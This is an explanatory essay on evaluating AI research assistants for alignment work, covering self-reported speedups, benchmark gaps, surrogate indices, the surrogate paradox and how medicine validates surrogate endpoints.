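Users' impressions are even easier to collect than ratings. The team could ask its 100 users every week how much time the assistant saved them. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has compared such impressions with measured times.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

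METR (2026) ran a follow-up experiment from August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and found a different effect. Tasks with AI took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the experiment. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. AI was likely to have helped most with the missing programmers and tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

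Programmers may therefore be right by now that AI makes them faster, but self-reports would still not be a good measure. Programmers reported a speedup in 2025 when the tools were slowing them down, so a similar report today cannot show whether the tools have improved. The team can still learn from users which features annoy them or which suggestions they ignore, but it should not use their estimates of time saved to choose between versions.

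Timing the work is better, but the second experiment shows that an objective measure can become less reliable as a tool improves. Some programmers ran an AI agent and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long either task took. Some chose different kinds of task because they had AI, or produced work of a different quality with it. The experiment still recorded hours per task, but neither the hours nor the tasks were quite comparable with those of a few months earlier.

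### Benchmark scores and work in the laboratory

Benchmarks don't use raters or self-reports, and they are usually quite reliable on tasks with clear answers. However, they test the AI system on its own, whereas the team wants to know what people achieve with it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this gap because of concern that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Leading models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biology knowledge, procedure design and troubleshooting. The study's 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

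Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

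The models helped less than their benchmark results suggested. This was partly because the work required manual skill, which benchmarks do not test, and partly because participants had difficulty getting good answers from the models, which often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those using AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

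Alignment researchers are not novices, and most of their work happens on computers, so the gap for them may be smaller. Models have also improved since 2025. But a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work remains even for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A benchmark is a good way for the team to reject a version that has become worse at basic tasks, but a higher score is weaker evidence that researchers will do better work.

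### When the tool changes what a measure means

Good writing used to be some evidence of good research. A clear, sophisticated paper took effort and skill to write, and people who put in that effort and had that skill were more likely to have done the research well. A language model can now produce sophisticated prose in seconds.

Kusumegi and colleagues studied papers from three large preprint repositories, where researchers post work before journals review it, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (December 2025). They used patterns in the text to estimate which papers were written with AI, and they treated later publication as a sign of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between people who use AI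 and those who don't may explain part of this result. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. Even so, an editor who still treated complex prose as a good sign would favour the wrong papers among those written with AI.

The most serious problem with short-term measures is that the assistant can change how a proxy relates to the true outcome, and the usual checks can miss this. A team could test writing quality against ten years of papers, find that it predicts success, and adopt it as a proxy. The evidence would be sound for work done without the assistant, but the team would then use the proxy to compare people with and without the assistant, where the old relationship is least likely to hold. Methods that combine several proxies into a surrogate index face the same risk. They rely on the comparability assumption, which is that the relationship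 stays the same.

The relationship between a short-term measure and the true outcome can change direction, as Kusumegi and colleagues found. The team could detect this by calculating the correlation separately for users and non-users once some outcomes are known. The assistant can also raise ratings without raising the chance of success, which is harder to detect. Suppose that in both groups, each extra point on a plan's rating goes with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of success. The assistant raises the average rating by one point, so the team predicts ten more successes per hundred projects. If the assistant did this only by improving the prose, the true gain is zero. Every user's rating is one point too high, but better-rated plans still succeed more often within each group, so both correlations stay positive. Only a comparison of the two groups' actual outcomes would reveal the error.

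The team can test for the simplest version of this before the trial begins. It has the assistant rewrite 40 plans that researchers wrote before they had access to it, without changing the proposed research, and asks an editor to confirm that the content is the same. Raters then receive one version of each plan, chosen at random. If rewriting alone raises scores by 0.6 points, a rise of 0.6 points in the trial would not be evidence of better ideas. Putting every plan into a standard format before rating it, as the team intends to do for the final judging, should reduce the effect.

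This test would not have caught the problem that Si and colleagues found. Reviewers in their experiment liked the AI ideas because of the research they proposed, and an editor cannot remove that appeal without changing the plan. Researchers have to carry out appealing ideas to find out whether they are also good.

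## Combining short-term measures into a surrogate index

Every measure on the team's list misses something. Using several together should help, but then the team needs a rule for weighing them. If a new version of the assistant raises ratings but lowers the replication rate, someone has to decide whether that is an improvement. Its developers may be tempted to give more weight to whichever measure went up.

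*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine short-term measures into one index, using weights taken from older data. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) describes one use of the method, in a study of free college tuition. The researchers wanted to know, several years before the students could graduate, how tuition grants would affect graduation.

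### How the method works

The method needs two sets of data. The older set contains the proxies and the long-run outcome. The new experiment contains the proxies and a record of who received the treatment, but its outcomes have not arrived yet. The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. Fit a model to the older data that predicts the outcome from the proxies.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of everyone in the new experiment.
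3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Suppose the team has records of several hundred alignment projects that started more than three years ago. It knows how experts rated each proposal, whether the key result replicated at six months, and whether judges later called the project a success. A regression on these records gives:

Index = 0.10 + 0.30*R* + 0.10*E*

Here *R* is 1 if the key result replicates and 0 if it doesn't. *E* is 1 if experts rate the proposal above the median score of the older proposals, and 0 otherwise. The predicted chance of success is 10% when *R* and *E* are both 0, and 50% when both are 1.

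In the new experiment, 100 researchers use the current version of the assistant and 100 use a new one. After six months the team finds:

| | Current version | New version | Change | Weight | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key result replicates | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| Proposal rated in top half | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Average index | 0.27 | 0.32 | | | +0.05 |

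The team would estimate that the new version leads to five more successes per hundred projects.

In general, let *S* be the proxies, *Y* the outcome and *W* the treatment, with *W* = 1 for people who receive it. The index μ(*s*) is the average of *Y* in the older data among cases whose proxies equal *s*. The estimated effect is the average of μ(*S*) where *W* = 1 minus its average where *W* = 0. With a linear model like the team's, this is the sum of the treatment effects on the proxies, each multiplied by that proxy's weight. Athey and colleagues also allow for non-linear models and for characteristics recorded before the experiment, such as a researcher's seniority.

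An advertising example shows why several proxies are safer than one. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy the item. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without creating any interest in the item, so an index based only on clicks would overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. Replication plays a similar role in the team's index, because polished writing can improve a rating without making an experiment replicate.

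The index cuts the wait from three years to six months, but the team has to keep both versions unchanged throughout.

### Three assumptions

The change in the index equals the true effect on the outcome if three assumptions hold. Random assignment guarantees the first, which Athey and colleagues call unconfoundedness. This assumption fails if researchers volunteer for the new version and the most capable volunteer first.

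The second assumption, surrogacy, is that among projects with the same proxy values, the chance of success doesn't depend on which version the researcher used. It fails if the version affects success in a way the proxies don't capture. For example, one version might do more to help researchers explain their findings to AI developers, so that more of the findings get used. Neither replication nor a proposal's rating would reflect this, so the index would be too low for that version.

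The same problem arises when the treatment continues after the team measures the proxies. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that many experiments on online platforms have continuing treatments. In the team's trial, experts rate a proposal in the first weeks, but the assistant keeps influencing the project for months.

Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the proxies. Able researchers tend to write better proposals and to succeed for other reasons too, so in older data a top-half rating partly reflects ability. If the new version lifts weaker researchers' proposals into the top half, their ratings rise but their ability does not. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes of this kind lead an index to overestimate long-run effects.

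In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, David McKenzie gives an example from employment policy. Suppose some young women in Jordan always work, some never do, and some work only while an employer receives a subsidy for hiring them. In past records, women who work at 23 usually work at 30, because most of them belong to the first group. A subsidy raises employment at 23 only in the third group, whose members stop working when it ends. An index based on those records would wrongly predict a lasting gain. Surrogacy holds only if the same proxy value predicts the same long-term outcome, however a person reached that value.

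The third assumption, comparability, is that projects with the same proxies have the same chance of success in the new experiment as in the older data. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' early ratings overestimated AI-written ideas more than human ones, so an index fitted to human-written proposals could badly overrate proposals written with AI. The team cannot avoid this by using recent data, because its outcome takes three years to arrive. The index can only be fitted to research that started at least three years ago, when researchers used much weaker AI tools or none.

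Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets cannot reveal whether these assumptions hold, since the treatment and the outcome never appear together for the same person. They do show what determines the size of the error. Let *m*(*s*, *w*) be the average outcome in the experiment among people with proxies *s* and treatment *w*. Let ρ be the share of people treated and ρ(*s*) the share treated among people with proxies *s*. If only surrogacy fails, then without background characteristics the true effect minus the estimate is the average of:

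[*m*(*S*, 1) − *m*(*S*, 0)] × ρ(*S*)(1 − ρ(*S*)) / (ρ(1 − ρ))

The first factor is the effect left over once the proxies are known. The second is close to 1 when the proxies barely reveal who had the treatment. If only comparability fails, the error is the average of:

[*m*(*S*, new) − *m*(*S*, old)] × (ρ(*S*) − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ))

Here *m*(*s*, new) and *m*(*s*, old) are the average outcomes at proxy values *s* in the experiment and in the older data. The error is small when the treatment barely changes the proxies. It is zero if the difference between them is the same at every *s*, because the predictions for the treatment and control groups are then wrong by the same amount. Comparability therefore matters most for a tool that raises the proxies a lot.

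### Six quarters of data for a nine-year outcome

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a programme that California introduced in the 1980s to help welfare recipients find work. Researchers had assigned people to it at random and tracked them for nine years (36 quarters). In Riverside, 4,405 people could use the programme's services and 1,040 could not. Over that period, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

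Athey and colleagues then checked whether someone could have estimated this figure much earlier. They fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had taken part in the programme there. The proxies were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. They applied the index to Riverside and compared it with a simpler method, which assumes the average effect so far will last.

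| Quarters of data | Estimate if the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the simple method's estimate was almost twice the true effect. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the early gains faded. The index did equally well on earnings, estimating an effect of $239 a quarter when the true effect was $249.

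The surrogate index estimate was also more precise than the estimate based on the nine-year outcome. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard errors, and in their employment estimates the standard error fell even more, from 1.2 points to 0.6. The prediction is more precise because it leaves out events unrelated to the proxies. Someone may lose a job in year seven because a factory closes, which adds noise to the real outcome but not to the prediction.

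This result is impressive, but the outcome was fairly easy to predict because one-sixth of the nine-year average, the first six quarters, had already happened. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) uses the same Californian data but predicts employment in the last year alone. Carrying forward the average effect from the first eight years gave an estimate outside the true effect's confidence interval. An index came closer, and it improved when the data covered eight years instead of four and included earnings and welfare as well as employment.

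An evaluator in the 1980s also could not have known that six quarters were enough. With only one quarter, the index would have missed most of the effect. Athey and colleagues could choose the right number only because they had the nine-year results. They suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched long-run outcomes, for later studies of similar programmes to reuse, but no such record exists for AI research assistants.

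Having the real outcomes also let them test the assumptions. After accounting for six quarters of proxies, the programme's remaining effect was only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, so surrogacy passed the test. Comparability failed because people in Riverside had employment rates 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same proxies and background, a gap about three times its standard error. The index may still have worked because a uniform gap lowers both groups' rates equally and cancels out in the comparison, but their test would not show whether the weights also differed between counties.

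Without the assumptions, the same data barely constrain the effect. If Athey and colleagues drop surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

### Where the index missed

One success in one programme is limited evidence. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise with nine randomised trials in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The treatments included cash transfers, deworming pills and psychotherapy, and follow-up lasted 5 to 20 years. The main analysis fitted each index to the trial's own control group, which made comparability about as plausible as it can be.

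All ten versions of the method tested gave estimates that were too low on average. In the version studied most closely, the average error was −0.05 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was about 0.105, so the index captured roughly half of it. Standard errors were 52% as large as those from the real outcomes, so the estimates were considerably more precise but centred on the wrong value.

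Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is that the proxies missed some of the ways the treatments helped. A deworming pill might raise adult income through schooling, which the trial measured, and through social skills, which it did not. They also think the prediction models contributed, because their forecasts varied much less from person to person than the outcomes did. This explanation is weaker, since even perfectly calibrated forecasts vary less than the outcomes they predict.

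Bernard and colleagues found no relationship between how well an index predicted the outcome and how well it estimated the treatment's effect, even though the correlation between predicted and real outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. A model can predict accurately from things the treatment never changes. For example, an index of alignment research could rely on a researcher's past record, which would predict success quite well but wouldn't measure the assistant's effect.

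The errors also seemed larger for complex treatments. Their average size was 0.107 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 for simple treatments, though with only 16 treatments this difference could be due to chance. An AI research assistant would count as complex, since it does different things for different people.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an index as a lower bound on a treatment's benefits, but this is risky for any single decision. They estimate that the error has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten indices would overstate the effect. Their trials may also be unusually favourable cases, because researchers tend to pay for long follow-ups when early results look strong and likely to last.

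In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) found a larger error in a single programme. Job Corps trains disadvantaged young people in the United States, and a randomised trial showed that it raised earnings in the fourth year by $15.30 a week. Hung and Chen randomly split the trial's participants into an "older" sample and a "new" one, so the two were comparable by design. An index based on earnings and employment in the second and third years estimated the gain at $7.05 a week. The true effect on the share of weeks in work was 2.87 percentage points, and the index estimated 0.80.

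The likely cause is that trainees earn less while they are in training. In most data, low early earnings are a bad sign because they often reflect low ability, but for trainees they are partly an investment. Similarly, an assistant that persuades people to spend four months building better experimental tools could look harmful at six months and turn out to be very useful later.

Hung and Chen reduced the error by using two other facts about participants, whether they had a school-equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language, as indirect signs of unmeasured traits such as ability. Their corrected estimate was $16.43, but its standard error was $7.92, compared with $5.49 for the estimate made by waiting for the outcomes.

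A surrogate index can also overestimate long-term effects for reasons other than ability. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers cases where early success attracts later investment. Alignment projects that replicate early may win more funding and staff, which then help them succeed. An index would include the effect of that later help in its estimate of the effect of replication. If the new assistant produces many more replications but funders have no more money to give, the prediction will be too high.

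### The surrogate paradox

An index that is too low or too high can still rank the better version first. But it ranks the worse version first in the surrogate paradox, where a treatment improves a proxy that is positively related to the outcome, yet worsens the outcome itself. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known case, heart-rhythm drugs.

Suppose the new version of the team's assistant tends to recommend similar ideas to everyone. Each proposal looks good on its own, and the experiments replicate, but more of the projects duplicate one another. As a result, fewer of them change anyone's later decisions, which a project must do to meet the team's definition of success. If this lowers the chance of success by 0.06, the true effect is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01.

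| Project at six months | Success with current version | Success with new version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither replicated nor rated in top half | 10% | 4% |
| Rated in top half only | 20% | 14% |
| Replicated only | 40% | 34% |
| Both | 50% | 44% |
| All projects | 27% | 26% |

With either version of the tool, projects with better proxies succeed more often, and the new version gives more projects good proxies. But the new version lowers the overall success rate. Surrogacy fails because projects with the same proxies are less likely to succeed than before. Strictly, comparability fails too, because the older data contain no projects from a time when everyone received similar suggestions.

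No correlation between proxy and outcome, however strong, can rule this out. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that it can happen even when the proxy causes better outcomes on average. For example, getting an early replication might raise the chance of success for 60 of every 100 researchers and lower it by the same amount for the other 40, who can get one only by switching to a safe, dull question. Replication would then help on average, but an assistant that increased it only among those 40 would do harm.

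*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- With or without the treatment, people with higher values of the proxy tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the proxy upwards, or at least not downwards, across its whole range.
- Among people with the same value of the proxy, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

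The team can check the second condition at six months, but it can't check the third, which fails in the example, until the true outcomes arrive.

An evaluator who cannot wait for the true outcomes has to judge whether to trust a proxy. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for this. Might the treatment do direct harm that bypasses the proxy? Might the proxy and the outcome be related only because something else affects both? Might the people whose proxy the treatment changes be different from the people whose outcomes depend on the proxy? An evaluator who can answer "probably not" to all three has more reason to trust the proxy. Those answers are hard to give for an AI research assistant, because it may narrow the range of ideas, its users differ in ability, and it may favor safe, dull questions.

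The paradox is probably uncommon, at least on online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Exceptions included changes to signals of content quality, because lower-quality content can attract more use at first and less later. Changes to AI research assistants may resemble these exceptions more than typical product changes, since ratings of proposals also measure immediate appeal.

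### When ratings lose their meaning

Comparability can fail even when the range of ideas does not narrow. Suppose AI polish makes expert ratings uninformative in both groups, so the true weight of a top-half rating falls from 0.10 to zero. The rise in ratings then adds nothing to the outcome, so the true gain is only the 0.03 from replication, while the index still gives 0.05.

In this case, the team would release the right version but expect too much from it. If the ideas also became narrower, the true effect would be 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03. The team could guard against the loss of meaning by recalculating the index without the ratings. A version that looks better only because of its ratings deserves more suspicion than one that also replicates more often.

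### False precision

The index's small standard errors can make these mistakes look well supported. If the two proxies are unrelated within each group and the team treats the weights as exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gain runs from about 1 to 9 points. It excludes zero, so the team would call the improvement statistically significant. It also excludes the true effect of −1 point, because it accounts for chance differences between the groups but not for the possibility that the index is wrong.

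Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem on platforms, where a precise estimate that later proves false can destroy people's trust in the method. Many workshop participants doubted that an index fitted to ordinary user records could meet the assumptions. For example, people with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, and adjusting for recorded characteristics is unlikely to remove this effect completely. Nevertheless, experts from two organisations reported that such indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the real long-run outcomes. A biased index can still be useful for choosing between versions, although participants cautioned that many of these comparisons had too little data to detect a serious failure.

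The participants concluded that nobody can validate an index without at least some long-run experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting a leftover effect of −6 points once the three-year verdicts arrive, even one such experiment would need roughly 800 researchers in each group, and the team has 100.

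## Validating a proxy against clinical trials

Medical researchers have run many of the long experiments that evaluators of AI research tools lack, and some have shown that a sensible proxy was badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Some drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

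Every patient first took one of the drugs. Only those who tolerated it, and whose extra beats it suppressed, were then randomised to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, so the proxy had already improved in everyone who was randomised. In 1989 the trial's investigators reported that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 33 patients taking them died that way or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 taking a placebo.

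Nicole Gormley of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited this case of the surrogate paradox as a warning in the FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), a transcript of a debate about a new proxy for cancer trials. The extra heartbeats did predict death, so a study of past patients' records would have supported the proxy. But those records could not have shown how the drugs would affect the heart.

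### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard that would exclude such a proxy. Under Prentice's definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The FDA summarises the criteria as two conditions:

- The proxy correlates with the outcome.
- The treatment's effect on the proxy captures its full effect on the outcome.

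Extra heartbeats met the first condition but failed the second, which is essentially the surrogacy assumption behind a surrogate index. A proxy is most likely to meet this assumption when the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing the proxy. Gormley gives the count of CD4 immune cells in people with HIV as an example of a proxy that comes close. Cancer proxies rarely come close, because a cancer can shorten life in several ways and the proxy may reflect only some of them. A drug can also cause deaths unrelated to the cancer.

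The FDA thinks hardly any proxy can meet Prentice's criteria. The criteria are also hard to test. To check the second condition, an evaluator looks for any effect of the treatment that remains after accounting for the proxy, but a small trial often has too few patients to detect one, so a bad proxy could pass.

### Better patients or better treatments

Later methods pool many trials and measure two associations. The individual-level association is the tendency of patients with a better proxy to have better outcomes. The trial-level association is the tendency of treatments with larger effects on the proxy to have larger effects on the outcome. Researchers usually report the trial-level association as R², a number from 0 to 1 that gives the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome explained by their effects on the proxy. Each comparison of two treatments adds one data point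 to this calculation, however many patients took part.

A proxy can predict which patients will do worse without predicting how well a drug will work. *Measurable residual disease is not a universally reliable surrogate for progression-free survival* (Simon and Al-Sawaf, 2026) discusses an analysis by Wang and colleagues of 43 trials in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. Patients who still had detectable cancer cells after treatment had 3.67 times the risk of progression or death. But the trial-level R² was only 0.06, so how well a drug cleared the cells barely predicted how long it delayed progression or death.

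One plausible explanation is that some patients have leukaemia that is easy to treat. They clear their cancer cells and stay well for longer whichever drug they take. Similarly, able researchers may do well with any assistant. A strong correlation between ratings and success among the team's past projects would be only an individual-level association.

### Evidence levels and thresholds

Agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for often use a three-level framework developed by Ciani and colleagues. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement*, describe it, with level 1 as the strongest evidence:

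| Level | What the evidence shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The proxy plausibly lies on the path from the disease to the outcome | Knowledge of the disease |
| 2 | Patients with a better proxy have better outcomes | Observational studies or trials |
| 1 | Treatments that improve the proxy more also improve the outcome more | Randomised trials |

Extra heartbeats had level 2 and level 3 evidence as a proxy. Level 1 evidence should come from trials of the same disease and class of treatment, because a proxy that works for one class may not work for another. Lower LDL cholesterol is a valid proxy for fewer cardiovascular deaths when the drug is a statin, but it seems less predictive for fibrates, which lower cholesterol differently.

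Agencies have not agreed on how strong a level 1 association must be. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) is one of the few to give numbers. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) explains that IQWiG considers a proxy highly reliable if the 95% confidence interval for the trial-level correlation lies entirely at or above 0.85, and invalid if the interval lies entirely at or below 0.70. These limits correspond to R² values of 0.72 and 0.49.

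Using the whole interval makes the test much harder to pass. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applies the same cut-offs to the estimated correlation alone. An estimate of 0.9 from a few trials would count as strong under that rule, even if the interval extended down to 0.5.

Some proxies pass this kind of validation. Taylor and colleagues describe evidence from 66 trials in chronic kidney disease, where the proxy is how fast the kidneys' filtering rate falls over three years and the outcome is usually kidney failure or a similarly severe loss of function. The trial-level R² was 0.97, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.00. When a treatment slowed the decline by 0.75 millilitres per minute per year (adjusted for body size), the risk of the outcome was 23% lower on average. Treatments that did not slow the decline had little effect on the outcome. This proxy has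 an unusual advantage because nobody reaches kidney failure without first losing filtering capacity.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A proxy that is more weakly associated with the outcome can still be informative if a treatment changes the proxy enough. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the proxy that lets an evaluator predict a nonzero effect on the outcome, after allowing for uncertainty in the prediction.

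Suppose that in past trials of research assistants, each 10-point rise in the percentage of plans rated "good" went with a 5-point rise in the percentage of successful projects, and that predictions for a new trial are accurate to within 6 points.

| Rise in plans rated "good" | Predicted rise in success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4 points | −2 to +10 |
| 12 points | 6 points | 0 to +12 |
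| 16 points | 8 points | +2 to +14 |

The threshold is 12 points. If an assistant raised good ratings by 8 points, the team's best guess would be a benefit, but they could not rule out harm. If the predictions were less accurate, the threshold would be higher.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) describes a review of a cancer drug in which the proxy was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died, and the outcome was survival. The proxy predicted a survival benefit only if a drug lowered the risk of recurrence or death by at least 23%. The drug under review lowered it by 43%, which supported the manufacturer's argument that patients would live longer.

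### The proxy for multiple myeloma

The 2024 FDA meeting concerned multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Trials had become very slow because treatment had improved. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease as an Intermediate Clinical Endpoint for Multiple Myeloma* (Landgren and Devlin, 2024) estimates that a trial in newly diagnosed patients would need at least two years to enrol everyone, then eight or more to show that a treatment delayed the disease. An older proxy, the share of patients whose cancer responds to treatment, was also becoming less useful. In one trial, that share was 93% with the new treatment and 81% without it, which left later treatments little room to do better. AI benchmarks have the same problem once every model scores near the top.

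The proposed replacement was the absence of "minimal residual disease". Patients meet this standard if ordinary tests show a complete response and a more sensitive test, which can detect one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones, finds none.

A group led by Landgren and Devlin and an international group called I2TEAMM each pooled patient-level data to test this proxy. The main outcome in both analyses was progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. The FDA then analysed data from both groups together.

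| Analysis | Patients | Individual-level result | Trial-level R² for progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgren and Devlin | 4,907, newly diagnosed | Odds of staying progression-free 4.7 times as high without residual disease | 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the method |
| I2TEAMM | 4,733, newly diagnosed and relapsed | Risk of progression or death 69% to 76% lower without residual disease | 0.66 to 0.73 |
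| FDA | 11,019, newly diagnosed and relapsed | Odds of a better outcome 2.8 to 7.7 times as high without residual disease | Above 0.5 overall, but weak or absent in two of three patient groups |

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Landgren and Devlin give the example of one patient with a 75% chance of remaining progression-free for four years (odds of 3 to 1) and another with a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2). The odds ratio is 6, although the first patient's chance is only a little over twice the second's.

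Landgren and Devlin's trial-level result is based on just eight comparisons between treatments. In four of them, the treatments differed significantly in how many patients became free of residual disease. Progression-free survival also differed in all four, and overall survival in three. Among the other four comparisons, progression-free survival differed in one and overall survival in none. This is a good record for a proxy, but a few more trials could change it considerably.

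By IQWiG's standard, the proxy falls between reliable and invalid. The lower bounds of Landgren and Devlin's intervals for R² were between 0.43 and 0.64, depending on the method, below the 0.72 required for a reliable proxy. *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma*, a later analysis with more data (20 comparisons), did not settle the matter. It found an R² of 0.71, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.89, and leaving out a single comparison could move the estimate as low as 0.63 or as high as 0.80.

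In the FDA's analysis, the trial-level association also varied by patient group, and was moderate to strong only among newly diagnosed patients who could not have a stem-cell transplant, a group with seven comparisons. For overall survival, R² was below 0.5 even when the FDA combined all the groups. The surrogate threshold effect ranged from an odds ratio of 2.12 to 12.3. If 25% of patients on the standard treatment became free of residual disease, 41% of those on a new treatment would have to do so to reach the lowest threshold, and 80% to reach the highest. The FDA could not calculate a threshold for relapsed patients because it had only four comparisons.

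A trial called BELLINI was a direct counterexample. Adding the drug venetoclax to a standard treatment left more patients free of residual disease and delayed progression, but patients who took it had a higher risk of death. The FDA had seen a similar pattern with a family of lymphoma drugs called PI3 kinase inhibitors. Six trials suggested that these drugs might shorten lives, though the early measures looked favourable in five of them.

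### A unanimous vote for an unproven proxy

The FDA told its advisers that the proxy was not a validated surrogate, but all 12 voting members supported using it for accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone has confirmed that it helps patients live longer or better. The proxy only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. Ravi Madan of the National Cancer Institute said the measure was not a true surrogate, but that the committee was not being asked whether it was.

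I2TEAMM's statistician argued that a strong individual-level association could be enough to meet the lower standard. That argument is weak on its own, since extra heartbeats would have passed the same test. But the committee also had a moderate trial-level association to go on, and clearing more cancer cells is a direct effect on the disease. Neil Vasan, a breast cancer specialist, pointed out that a much-debated proxy in breast cancer, the absence of any remaining tumour at surgery, had a trial-level R² of just 0.03. Several members also relied on the requirement for a later trial to confirm the benefit, and on the FDA's power to withdraw a drug if that trial fails.

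In January 2026 the FDA published draft, non-binding recommendations on how companies should use the proxy (*Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma*, 2026). It asks companies to keep following patients in the same study for progression and survival, to support traditional approval (CancerNetwork, *FDA Issues Guidance on MRD CR Outcomes for Multiple Myeloma Approvals*). Some respondents wanted the FDA to extend the guidance to other blood cancers (Craven, 2026, *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*). Wang and colleagues' leukaemia results suggest that each cancer would need its own validation.

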